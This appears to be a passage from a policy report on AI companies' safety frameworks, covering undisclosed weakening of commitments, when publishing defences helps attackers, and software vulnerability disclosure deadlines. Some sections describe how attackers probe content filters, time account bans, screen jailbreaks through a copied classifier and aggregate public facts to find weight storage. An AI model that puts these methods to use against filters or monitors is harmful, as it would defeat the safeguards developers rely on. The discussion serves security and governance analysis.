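| **Meta** | 1.1 to 2, April 2026 | Itemised changelog | 81 | 67% | 42% |
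| **xAI** | December 2025 to June 2026 | None | 44 | No explanation to check | No explanation to check |

Long explanations were not clearly better than short ones. Anthropic used more than 14,000 words to explain version 3.0, including why it was loosening commitments that had applied regardless of what its competitors did. But it did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. For five other revisions, it published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every change to the text, though readers must work out which changes matter.

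Some plans changed without a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file containing version 1.1 of its framework with a different text under the same label, so a reference to "version 1.1" could mean either text. The new text no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable existing ones.

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so these changes do not show that the frameworks became weaker overall. Where companies had published an explanation, they left 70% of the weakened commitments undisclosed or only partly disclosed, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. The difference almost disappears if partial explanations count as disclosure, because companies were about as likely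 to mention the general subject in both cases but less likely to explain what had changed when a commitment became weaker.

Zhu warns against assuming that these omissions are intentional. Changelog writers may be more interested in the new measures they designed than in the old ones they replaced. They may also summarize a revision by theme and overlook individual promises that changed. Readers cannot tell from the documents alone whether anyone wanted to hide a change.

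The exact figures also depend on judgement. No one besides Zhu coded the changes independently. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the coding and ran the reliability checks, although Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. The models' classifications often differed on whether a change was fully or only partly announced. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes that companies had not mentioned at all fell from 53% to 30%, but the main figure fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is less sensitive to these judgements. No similar study covers other industries' safety rules, so it is hard to say whether 64% is unusually high.

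Outsiders can compare versions to demonstrate an unmarked omission that they could otherwise only suspect, as long as the old version is still available. Anthropic has a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework*, written for legal purposes, whose changelog lists four versions. Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three, so readers could see what Anthropic said had changed but could not check it.

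A law that regulates only redactions would not have required companies to disclose any of the 252 changes. A company that deletes a promise from its framework removes it from the full text too, so it has redacted nothing. California requires companies to justify material changes, but the justification can be general and need not list what the company altered. In the five explained revisions since California's law took effect, companies did not fully identify 67% of material changes, compared with 60% in the three earlier explained revisions. These revisions are too few to show what effect the law had, but they give no sign of improvement. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, which a redline would largely do automatically.

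### Holding a company to its text

Detailed promises have let people catch lapses and errors. Anthropic's first framework required it to test its models at fixed intervals, and in 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It could hardly have reported a missed deadline if it had promised only to test "regularly". Anthropic then lengthened the interval from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed tests.

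Readers have also caught ambiguous wording. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers were getting twice as much done. These are very different thresholds, because researchers could double their output without doubling the pace of progress. Within six weeks, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

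A more serious dispute began in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The Midas Project is a nonprofit whose monitoring service, according to Zhu, records changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Its complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as reaching the "High" threshold for cyberattack capabilities. The Midas Project argued that the *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards against such a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

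OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The company told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied with the law. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public did not learn whether the state accepted OpenAI's reading.

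Even so, the complaint made OpenAI explain in public what one of its safety rules meant and why it thought the rule did not apply. The Midas Project could get this explanation without inside information because OpenAI had published both the rule and its assessment of the model.

A similar complaint might be harder to bring now. Since May 2026, OpenAI's framework under California's SB 53 has been the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which contains no rule like the one the Midas Project relied on. The more specific *Preparedness Framework* remains public, but a critic who found that OpenAI had broken a promise in it might first have to show that SB 53 makes the promise binding. Anthropic similarly describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary and covers legal requirements in separate documents.

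## When does publishing a defence help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing the details of a defence does most harm when attackers would otherwise struggle to discover them and the defender cannot easily change them. Secrecy does little for a defence that anyone can test thousands of times at almost no cost. The risk that attackers will read about its safeguards could therefore justify a developer in withholding details of its security guards but not of its filters.

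### Kerckhoffs's principle

"Security by obscurity" is experts' dismissive name for the belief that hiding how a system works is enough to protect it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces computer scientists' distrust of secrecy to two statements. The first is one of the six principles for secure military communication that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, which says that a system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it "without causing trouble". The mathematician Claude Shannon later reduced this to a maxim: "The enemy knows the system being used."

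A system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. RSA, a widely used method of encryption, follows this rule. Anyone can look up how it works, and experts trust it because it has withstood years of public attacks. Only each user's private key is secret. A thief who steals one person's key still cannot read anyone else's messages, and the victim can make a new key.

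Some details of an AI developer's defences work like keys, because the company can easily replace them and losing one does not expose the others. Examples include passwords, the location of a decoy and the hours of a surprise inspection. All other details are part of the design, such as the fact that decoys exist or that two people must approve access to the model weights. Anthropic published part of its design when it announced its fake weights, but it kept their location secret.

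Kerckhoffs's distinction between a public design and a secret key is harder to apply to a trained classifier. An attacker with a copy could practise against it in private until something got through, so a developer has reason to withhold it. But the developer could not replace it as quickly as a password, which makes it a poor key by Kerckhoffs's standard, so the developer's safety should not depend on nobody ever obtaining a copy.

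Kerckhoffs advised armies to design codes that would stay secure even if stolen, but following his advice doesn't require them to disclose those codes to the enemy. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, since attackers first have to work out how it operates, but they object to relying on this. A writer for CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, accepts some blame for spreading the slogan "no security through obscurity" in 1990, but agrees that secrecy adds to an attacker's work.

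The principle also assumes that someone knows how to build a strong enough lock. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), law professor Peter Swire pointed out that in some periods the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers sent. It then made sense to hide the method as well as the key. Developers that still find jailbreaks in their own filters are in a similar position, and have a better case for some secrecy than a company that sells encryption.

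### Swire's model

In 2004 Swire turned these ideas into a general model and announced it to a mailing list of security researchers in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004). The announcement starts from the conflict between the programmers' cliché that there is no security through obscurity and the soldiers' cliché that loose lips sink ships.

The model sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of Swire's article, names the four combinations. The table adds an AI example of each.

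| | **Helps defenders little** | **Helps defenders a lot** |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the address of the company's head office | Open source: the design of its encryption |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the guards' timetable | Information sharing: a jailbreak that also works on rivals' models |

For security purposes, a company should publish its encryption design and withhold its timetable, while publishing its address makes no difference. A jailbreak is a harder case because rivals need to know about it to fix their own models, but publishing it would also inform anyone who wanted to use it. Software companies often handle this by telling defenders first and the public later.

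Five variables determine how much a hidden feature protects the defender:

- how well it stops a first attack;
- how many times attackers can try;
- how much they learn from each attempt;
- how easily they can tell one another what they learned;
- how far the defender can change the feature before the next attempt.

Swire's example was a pit covered with leaves. It works well against the first trespasser, but fails against anyone who watched the fall or heard from the survivor where the pit was. If the owner fills in the pit every night and digs another elsewhere, the next trespasser won't know where it is.

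Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) pointed out that the model ranks things only as high or low. Some invented numbers show how much the variables matter. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of revealing a hidden detail, and attackers get no better with practice. The chance that the detail stays hidden after *n* attempts is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 97% for three attempts, 50% for 69, and 5% for 300.

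Communication between attackers matters just as much. If a hundred attackers make three probes each without sharing what they find, about three of them will discover the secret. If they pool the results of all 300 probes, there is a 95% chance that all hundred will know it.

A defender who changes the detail after every 30 probes does much better. The detail then stays secret until the next change about 74% of the time, and anyone who discovers it has to start again after that change.

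These results depend heavily on the 1% chance of success per probe, which a real defender would have to guess. At 3%, the secret would have only a 5% chance of surviving 100 probes. Shostack + Friends Blog warned that defenders who underestimate how fast attackers learn will make bad decisions, telling themselves "that'll take them weeks to figure out". Swire agreed in a comment that attackers' learning is often hard to estimate.

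### A filter and a guard routine

A company might keep two weaknesses secret. Its filter doesn't check the footnotes of documents that users upload, so a dangerous request in a footnote gets through. The guards at its data centre leave a loading bay unwatched for six minutes during the 3 a.m. shift change. An attacker who doesn't know about either gap will probably fail at the first attempt.

Anyone with an account can probe the filter. A patient person could send 300 requests in an afternoon, and a simple program could send them in minutes. Attackers learn something from every attempt because they can see whether the filter blocked it, and anyone who finds a gap can post it online. The company should expect attackers to discover soon that the filter doesn't read footnotes, even if the published plan leaves this out. Making the filter read footnotes would be better than trying to keep the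 gap secret.

To probe the loading bay, an attacker has to send someone to a guarded building at night. A failed attempt may end in arrest, which discourages another and makes it hard for the intruder to tell the next one what they learned. It also warns the company, which can change the shift times the next day. There might only ever be three attempts, so the shift timetable has a good chance of staying secret, and publishing it would give attackers valuable information.

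However, secrecy protects only the part of the guards' routine that outsiders cannot see. Somebody in a parked car could legally watch the guards arrive every night for a month. If the gap is visible from the road, an attacker can easily probe the routine every night, and it starts to resemble the filter.

The filter is also easier to protect if the company can limit the number of probes. Suppose it bans any account after three suspicious requests. A student with one account then gets three probes, which give a 3% chance of finding the secret. An attacker needs a hundred accounts to make 300 probes. If each account requires a phone number and a payment card that together cost $20 to obtain, the attacker must spend $2,000 for a 95% chance of success, and must also keep the company from noticing that the accounts are connected. That would deter most students but might not deter a criminal group.

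Bans can also give information away. Swire contrasted a pit, which attackers discover when someone falls in, with a hidden camera, which can film a hundred intruders without any of them noticing. But acting on the pictures can reveal the camera. In the First World War, British intelligence decoded a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The British wanted the Americans to know, but made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government so that Germany would keep using the code.

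If an AI company that monitors conversations bans an account seconds after the third suspicious request, the user learns which requests looked suspicious and how many the company allows. Attackers would learn less if the company banned accounts in batches at irregular intervals, but dangerous users would stay active for longer. A company could reasonably block the most dangerous requests immediately and delay only the ban.

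A developer can limit how often attackers probe a model only while it keeps the model on its own servers, where it can count requests and close accounts. The security researcher Dave Aitel objected to Swire that hackers can run a program as often as they like. Swire replied that they cannot if the program runs on someone else's computer (quoted in Aitel, 2004, *Security & Obscurity*). Once the developer has released the weights, or a thief has copied them, anyone who has them can probe the model's built-in safeguards without limit and without the developer seeing it.

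Swire's model is a way of reasoning about secrecy, and few measurements support it. Aitel dismissed the article as "academic fluff". Swire (2004) repeated the remark in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, then asked where the analysis went wrong. Outsiders can still use the model's variables to question a developer's claim that publication would help attackers, by asking how many attempts an attacker gets and how quickly the developer could change what it is hiding.

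### How true information causes harm

Swire's model concerns secrets that attackers can discover by attacking. A plan can also help them in less direct ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued many of these in *Information Hazards*. He defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The table lists the six ways he identified that information can carry such a risk, each with an invented example from an AI plan.

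| Hazard | Source of the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Specific details | The exact wording of a jailbreak |
| **Idea** | A general idea, even without details | A remark that the monitoring cannot connect requests split between accounts |
| **Attention** | Emphasis on something already public | A ranking of the attacks the company fears most |
| **Template** | A model for others to imitate | An account of how the company's testers organised a break-in |
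| **Signalling** | What a message reveals about its sender | Heavy redactions in one chapter, which suggest a weakness there |
| **Evocation** | A vivid way of telling something | A dramatic story about a past attack that inspires imitators |

Publishing a known fact can do harm, contrary to a common argument, because it can draw attackers' attention to that fact (an "attention hazard"). Attackers have many options and have to find the few that might work. A company that publishes a ranking of its own weaknesses does part of this search for them, even if every weakness on it is already public.

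Conspicuous secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom notes that an adversary who sees someone trying to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls a rather dull book, made it a bestseller. A marked redaction carries some of this risk, but little if it hides something every large company has, such as a failed security drill.

Bostrom also classified hazards by their effects. Making an enemy stronger is an "enemy hazard", and losing valuable knowledge to another firm is an "intellectual property hazard". These correspond to two of Anthropic's reasons for redaction, preventing harm and protecting trade secrets. Bostrom's list also includes an "embarrassment hazard", but no state's redaction clause lets a developer remove text because it is embarrassing.

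An editor can use Bostrom's typology to notice risks in a draft, but not to settle whether to publish, because Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are or weigh them against the benefits of openness. A company that deleted every sentence with a conceivable hazard would have almost nothing left to publish.

### When a fix is slow or impossible

A developer weighing the harm of publishing against the benefit has to consider what defenders could do with the information. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would hold back the largest versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics used arguments from software security to reply that malicious people could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed it to prepare.

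Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that these critics had taken their conclusion from software security, where flaws are unusually easy to fix. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix to millions of computers, so publication quickly leads to better defences.

Other fields have no such remedy. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, as the only complete solution was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. In the 1960s, publishing how to enrich uranium would have been worse still, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb without helping its neighbour build a better shelter.

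Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. The people who gain most from a publication are in what the two called a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. The guards' timetable might be most useful to a criminal gang. A lone student could do little with it, and a foreign intelligence service could probably get it without help. The exact wording of a jailbreak would help even the student, because using it takes no skill.

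Shevlane and Dafoe argued that researchers should not justify publishing something by saying that someone else would soon publish it anyway. If everyone reasoned that way, nobody would withhold anything. They suggested that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. The same question applies to AI developers, since each could justify publishing a dangerous detail by saying that a rival was about to release it.

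"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Its main reason was that AI often exploits habits that people cannot easily change. For example, criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

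The argument only partly applies to published plans, because Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research that could become a tool for misuse, while a plan mostly describes defences. But defensive knowledge can also help an attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe cite Grover, a 2019 system that could both write fake news articles and detect them. When its creators used the detector to discard the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Someone with a copy of an AI company's classifier could filter draft jailbreaks the same way and send only those it didn't flag.

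The speed of repair also varies within a single plan. A company can replace a filter on its own servers for every user at once, so it may lose little by describing a flaw it has just fixed. Moving a badly placed wall in a data centre could take months, and the company cannot recall weights that a thief has already copied. Describing a flaw in the building before the work is done helps only thieves, unless the description makes the company do the work.

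### The case for openness

That last possibility is central to the argument for publishing more. Hall and colleagues point out that a flaw is in the system before anyone describes it. Hiding it doesn't stop an attacker from finding it, and a company that believes its secret is safe has less reason to fix it. Outsiders who can examine a system find flaws its builders missed, and when they publish them, other builders learn what to avoid.

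In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) modelled how attackers and well-meaning researchers respond when a system's owner hides or reveals how the system works. They proved that, under conditions they consider realistic, systems whose workings are hidden are more likely to suffer successful attacks. They acknowledge that the security field had previously relied on decades of experience, without a rigorous theory or much data.

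The proof is more relevant to some parts of a plan than to others, because the benefit of openness depends on whether researchers can use what they read. Thousands of people can test a filter from home, and a description of how it works would help them test it better. Hardly anyone outside the company can usefully examine a guards' timetable, so publishing it attracts burglars and brings in little help. Even for software, Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

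Hall and colleagues therefore disagree with Shevlane and Dafoe less than the titles of their papers suggest. They don't recommend disclosing every detail, and they report wide support among security experts for disclosure in stages. They also mention a comparison between AI and biosecurity, where flaws are similarly hard to fix. They add that people start to game a measure once they know it decides an important outcome, a problem with no good equivalent in computer security. For example, publishing the exact questions in a safety test could make the test worthless, because a developer could train its next model to pass them.

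Security engineers write threat models, which list the attacks a system should withstand and those it is not designed to stop. Hall and colleagues want AI developers to be much more thorough in listing the attacks they do not defend against. From Bostrom's point of view, however, such a list is an attention hazard, because it draws attackers' attention to the undefended places.

Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that its ASL-3 security standard does not cover insiders compromised by a state. This gave foreign intelligence services little help, since they would consider recruiting an employee whether or not they had read the footnote. But without it, legislators and customers might have assumed that the standard covered spies on the staff. Openness seems clearly better in this case, though it would be harder to defend if Anthropic had named the one team whose members it did not monitor.

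Swire also argued that companies with market power, and government agencies, tend to hide more about their security than is good for society, because they face too little pressure to improve. Frontier developers have few competitors, and most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. A developer may therefore be a poor judge of whether the public needs a detail, even if it sincerely believes the detail is dangerous.

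### Harmless facts that combine

Attackers can also combine published details that are harmless separately but useful together, which is known as the aggregation effect. Privacy researchers have demonstrated it repeatedly. Hall and colleagues recall that companies and public bodies used to publish "anonymized" records, including people's Netflix histories, after removing the names. Latanya Sweeney showed that date of birth, gender and postcode together could be enough to identify people in American medical data, though none of the three would identify most people alone. By the time the organisations understood the risk, they could not take back the data they had published.

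The same thing could happen to a published plan. Suppose a developer rents space in 25 data centres and writes in its framework, "We store model weights only at sites with guards on duty all night." Job advertisements show that six of the sites employ night guards. Planning records show that two of those six have applied to reinforce their walls. In a press release, a building firm thanks the developer for its business at one of those two. An attacker could use these sources to narrow the 25 possible sites to one without talking to anybody or breaking any law.

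An editor who checks the framework one sentence at a time would probably approve the line about guards, since it reveals no location and reassures the public. But an attacker can learn from that line which advertisements to look for. The developer could avoid this by writing that all its sites meet a certain security standard, if true, or that guards protect the weights at all times.

The aggregation effect can be used to justify hiding anything. Any fact might help an attacker when combined with some other fact, so a company that wants to avoid embarrassment can always make this claim. The claim is stronger when the company can show a person it trusts which other facts are involved and what an attacker would learn by combining them. The company in the example could do this in a few minutes, but it probably couldn't do it at all for a sentence about who sits on its safety committee.

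### Defences worth showing

Some defences work better when attackers know about them. Swire contrasted the hidden pit with a high wall, which attackers can see from far away. They can judge how strong it is and decide not to attack.

Suppose a gang expects to sell an AI company's stolen weights for $10 million if it succeeds and to lose $2 million if it fails. If it thinks it has a 30% chance of success, its expected profit is $1.6 million ($3 million from success minus $1.4 million from failure). The company then publishes the results of its latest drills, in which testers posing as burglars nearly always failed. If the gang lowers its estimate to 10%, it expects to lose $800,000 on average, so a rational gang would not attempt the theft, even though the company's defences have not changed.

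Publishing a defence deters attackers only if the defence is strong and the description is believable. A promise of "appropriate" security would not change a gang's estimate of its chances. Drill results confirmed by an outside body might, but if the testers usually succeeded, publishing them would invite an attack. A company with bad results therefore has a security reason to wait until they improve. But if most companies with good results publish, attackers will suspect that those that don't have weak defences.

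Deterrence also depends on the attacker. If a published defence makes a gang give up on one company, the gang may try another with weaker defences, so publishing protects the first company but not the public. An intelligence service may want the model's weights so badly that no published drill would discourage it, and it could use the drill's description to decide how many people to send.

Announced decoys can deter people too, because an intruder who knows that some of the weights are fake has to doubt everything he finds. The company gives up the chance to surprise intruders, but it may discourage some people from breaking in at all.

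### AI tools that gather public facts

Obscurity once protected companies largely because looking things up took effort. In a 2004 article, Swire discussed how search engines were enlarging the public domain. AI tools go further because they can read what they find and work out how it fits together. In the data-centre example, a person would need 100 hours to read 2,000 advertisements and planning records at three minutes each. A group of AI agents could do it in an afternoon and repeat the search every week to catch anything new.

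AI tools also help attackers who lack skill. In 2001 security experts told Swire that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. They said many hackers followed written instructions and had no idea what to do if a step failed. An AI model can explain the failed step, unless its own safeguards stop it. More people can then use a published detail, which widens Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone at the lower end. Automated systems that search for jailbreaks also increase the number of probes, so the details of a public filter will not stay secret as long.

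Defenders can use the same tools. A company could watch for accounts that probe its filters in similar ways, and change the filters more often. It could also test a draft plan before publishing it by asking an AI agent to find the site where the company stores its weights, first using only public records and then using the records and the draft together. If the agent finds the site both times, deleting the sentence about guards would protect very little, and the more urgent problem is that public records reveal the site. If the agent succeeds only with the draft, the company has good evidence for cutting or rewriting the sentence.

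A clean result would not stay valid for long. If the company published the plan in March, a supplier might issue the revealing press release in June. Better tools might also find a connection that the first agent missed. By then, other people would have their own copies of the plan.

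## What does the disclosure of software vulnerabilities teach?

Security researchers who find a flaw in a company's software usually report it to the company privately, then publish the details on a set date even if the company has not fixed it. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry. AI developers could handle some redactions similarly, by telling readers what kind of information is missing and when they will publish it. However, many weaknesses in AI models are harder to fix than software flaws, and a developer may still be using the defences its plan describes when the date arrives.

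### From secrecy to deadlines

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something it should not, such as reveal a password. The program's maker, or vendor, fixes it by releasing an update called a patch. In the 1990s, researchers who found a flaw were expected to tell the vendor and keep quiet until a patch was ready. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which handles vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, worked this way.

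When flaws were kept quiet, some vendors put off fixing them. Researchers responded with "full disclosure", posting flaws on public mailing lists before any patch existed, sometimes with working attack code. Supporters argued that this forced vendors to act, while opponents said it left users defenceless.

In October 2000 CERT/CC announced a compromise under which it would publish each vulnerability 45 days after the first report, "regardless of the existence or availability of patches" (CERT/CC 2000). Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days" (GovTech).

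Telling the vendor about a flaw first and the public later became known as coordinated disclosure, but many researchers still let the vendor decide when the public was told. Members of Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had done this for more than a decade before the team existed. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came, so the team gave vendors 90 days before making a flaw public.

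### The steps of a case

Suppose a Project Zero researcher reports a flaw in a phone's photo viewer to the phone's maker on March 1. The report includes a detailed technical description, which the team warns it will publish in 90 days, on May 30. The maker confirms the flaw, then writes and tests a patch. The researcher often helps, because a first patch may be incomplete or introduce another flaw. On May 30 the team publishes its report so that defenders can check the patch and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

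If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. By July 2025 Google had granted extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. These included Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, for which it allowed 216 days.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the 45-day limit introduced in 2000. The centre will negotiate another date with a vendor, for example when a fix requires changing an established technical standard. It may publish early if attackers are using the flaw.

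In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publicly announces, within about a week, that it has reported a flaw (Willis, 2025). It names the vendor and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline. It withholds the technical details and anything else that it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw. The notice is mainly for companies further down the supply chain. A chip maker may fix its software months before phone makers pass the fix on to their customers. With early notice, the phone makers know to ask for it.

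The notices also show the public which companies are slow to fix flaws. On November 3, 2026, Project Zero listed 44 unfixed flaws that were still within the deadline and six that had passed it. Five of the six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and two of those had been awaiting a fix since March 17.

### What publication does to vendors and attackers

There is good evidence that publishing a flaw makes vendors patch it faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any day, it would take about 34 days to reach an even chance of having released one. At 5% a day, it would take about 14 days.

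Project Zero's record also suggests that deadlines speed up fixes. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws it had reported with a 90-day deadline, either on time or within a short extension. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, though other things changed in those years too, so the deadline may not explain all of the improvement.

Publication also attracts attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured this with 14 honeypots, computers that have no legitimate users and exist to record attacks. They chose 328 vulnerabilities at random and counted the attacks on each during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They used vulnerabilities that were still secret as a comparison group.

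Publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48. When a vendor revealed a flaw and its patch together, attacks rose by 0.25, though this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication if there was a patch and 40 days if there was not, which suggests that attackers studied the patches to learn about the flaws.

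These figures are fragile. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities during the study. In a regression that allowed for fixed differences between vulnerabilities, the effect of publication shrank to 0.11 attacks a day, and patches appeared to increase attacks instead of reducing them. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, which an AI developer has most reason to fear. But a later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, also found that attacks spread faster and reached more targets after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. Delaying publication therefore has some value, provided the vendor uses the time to fix the flaw.

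### How long a flaw stays secret

Delaying disclosure of a flaw protects nobody if attackers find it themselves in the meantime. Two studies from 2017 tried to estimate how often this happens.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND, 2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits, or working attacks, from 2002 to 2016. The exploits used flaws that had no public patch at the time. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter of the flaws stayed hidden for less than a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stock within a year. The share was below 1% for the first 90 days, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*.

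Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, reported higher rates of rediscovery. They examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The researchers had published higher rates for Chrome and Firefox three months earlier, but corrected them after finding that some "duplicates" were automatic entries or repeat reports from one person.

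The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Ablon and Bogart counted how many secret flaws became public within a year. Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many researchers were examining at once, and counted how many flaws a second person reported. The RAND collection probably also contained more flaws that only experts could find. At the RAND rate, if researchers withheld 1,000 flaws for 90 days, fewer than ten would become public in that time. At the rates in *Taking Stock*, other people would eventually find more than a hundred, many of them in the first month.

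Neither study could observe the most important case, in which an attacker finds a flaw and tells nobody. Lawfare raised this objection to RAND's measure, and it also applies to duplicate reports.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

Both studies describe a time when people did most of the searching. AI systems now find flaws much faster, and they need few clues. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes repairing a flaw in open-source web software in August. About ten minutes after the proposed fix appeared in public, someone was probing Madhavapeddy's website for the flaw. Madhavapeddy also discovered that an AI agent could find the flaw from a rough idea of what it was about.

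A fuller description helps even a weaker system. In an older experiment that Madhavapeddy cites, an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when it had a public description of each, but only one without the descriptions. Attackers often no longer wait for a description. In 2018–19, the first attack came about 63 days after the patch on average, and it now comes seven days before the patch.

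Project Zero and Anthropic have both responded by shortening their deadlines. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year. The team used to give users up to 30 days to install a patch before publishing the flaw. It has dropped this wait because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

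Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in other organisations' software, and it gives similar reasons in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). If one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and models can also help vendors write patches sooner. The company will still agree to longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

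| | Deadline in early December 2026 | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| **CERT/CC** | 45 days | None |
| **Project Zero** | 90 days | 60 days from February 2, 2027; 30 days from January 3, 2028 |
| **Anthropic** | 90 days | From January 1, 2027: 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 days for the rest |

Vendors warned Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers and push vendors to fix the flaws the team had found before more serious ones. Some vendors might decide they could not meet the deadline and stop trying.

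Data from the team's tracker support the first worry. On November 3, the tracker listed 57 reports from 2026 as closed. Vendors had dealt with 36 of them within 60 days and only 19 within 30. Unless vendors speed up, a 30-day deadline would expose most such flaws before they were fixed. Silvanovich did not mention the trial of early notices in the announcement, so it is unclear whether those will continue.

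Some programmers would give up most of the secrecy around vulnerability reports. Valsorda (2026), who once led security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that confidentiality matters much less when attackers can ask their own AI model to find the flaw. The developers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, now want reports of low and medium severity sent straight to their public bug list. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, urges other projects to do the same. Fox (2026), of the software company Red Hat, defends a process based on human judgement and trust, however fast AI becomes, in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*.

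### Redactions with an end date

The invented developer discussed earlier redacted a failed drill, in which its alarms missed an employee slowly copying model weights. If it followed the practice of software researchers, it might instead write in its framework in January, "We have withheld the result of one drill on theft by employees. We will publish it on July 1." The developer would have six months to improve the alarms. By the time the public learned in July what had gone wrong, a thief could no longer exploit the weakness.

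The first lesson is to withhold information only for a limited time. California's SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, but does not require them to publish it once the reason for secrecy has gone, so a redaction made to cover a two-month repair can become permanent.

The second is to announce that something exists before giving the details. The January note would let a legislator ask about the drill six months before the result came out. Such notes need careful wording, because Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that a hint about the type of weakness may be enough to find it. A note announcing "a drill on theft by employees" would reveal only a subject that every developer should be testing, while "a drill on slow copying" would give the weakness away. The danger is smaller for alarms, which outsiders cannot easily test, than for public software.

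The third lesson, and probably the most useful, is to set a default date for publication. The developer then has to explain any further delay, whereas without a date it has to decide to publish and can always find a reason to wait.

The deadline would be hard to enforce. A software deadline works because the researcher who found the flaw has the details and can publish them even if the vendor objects. With the drill, the developer found the weakness, has to repair it and controls the text, so nobody else could publish the result on July 1.

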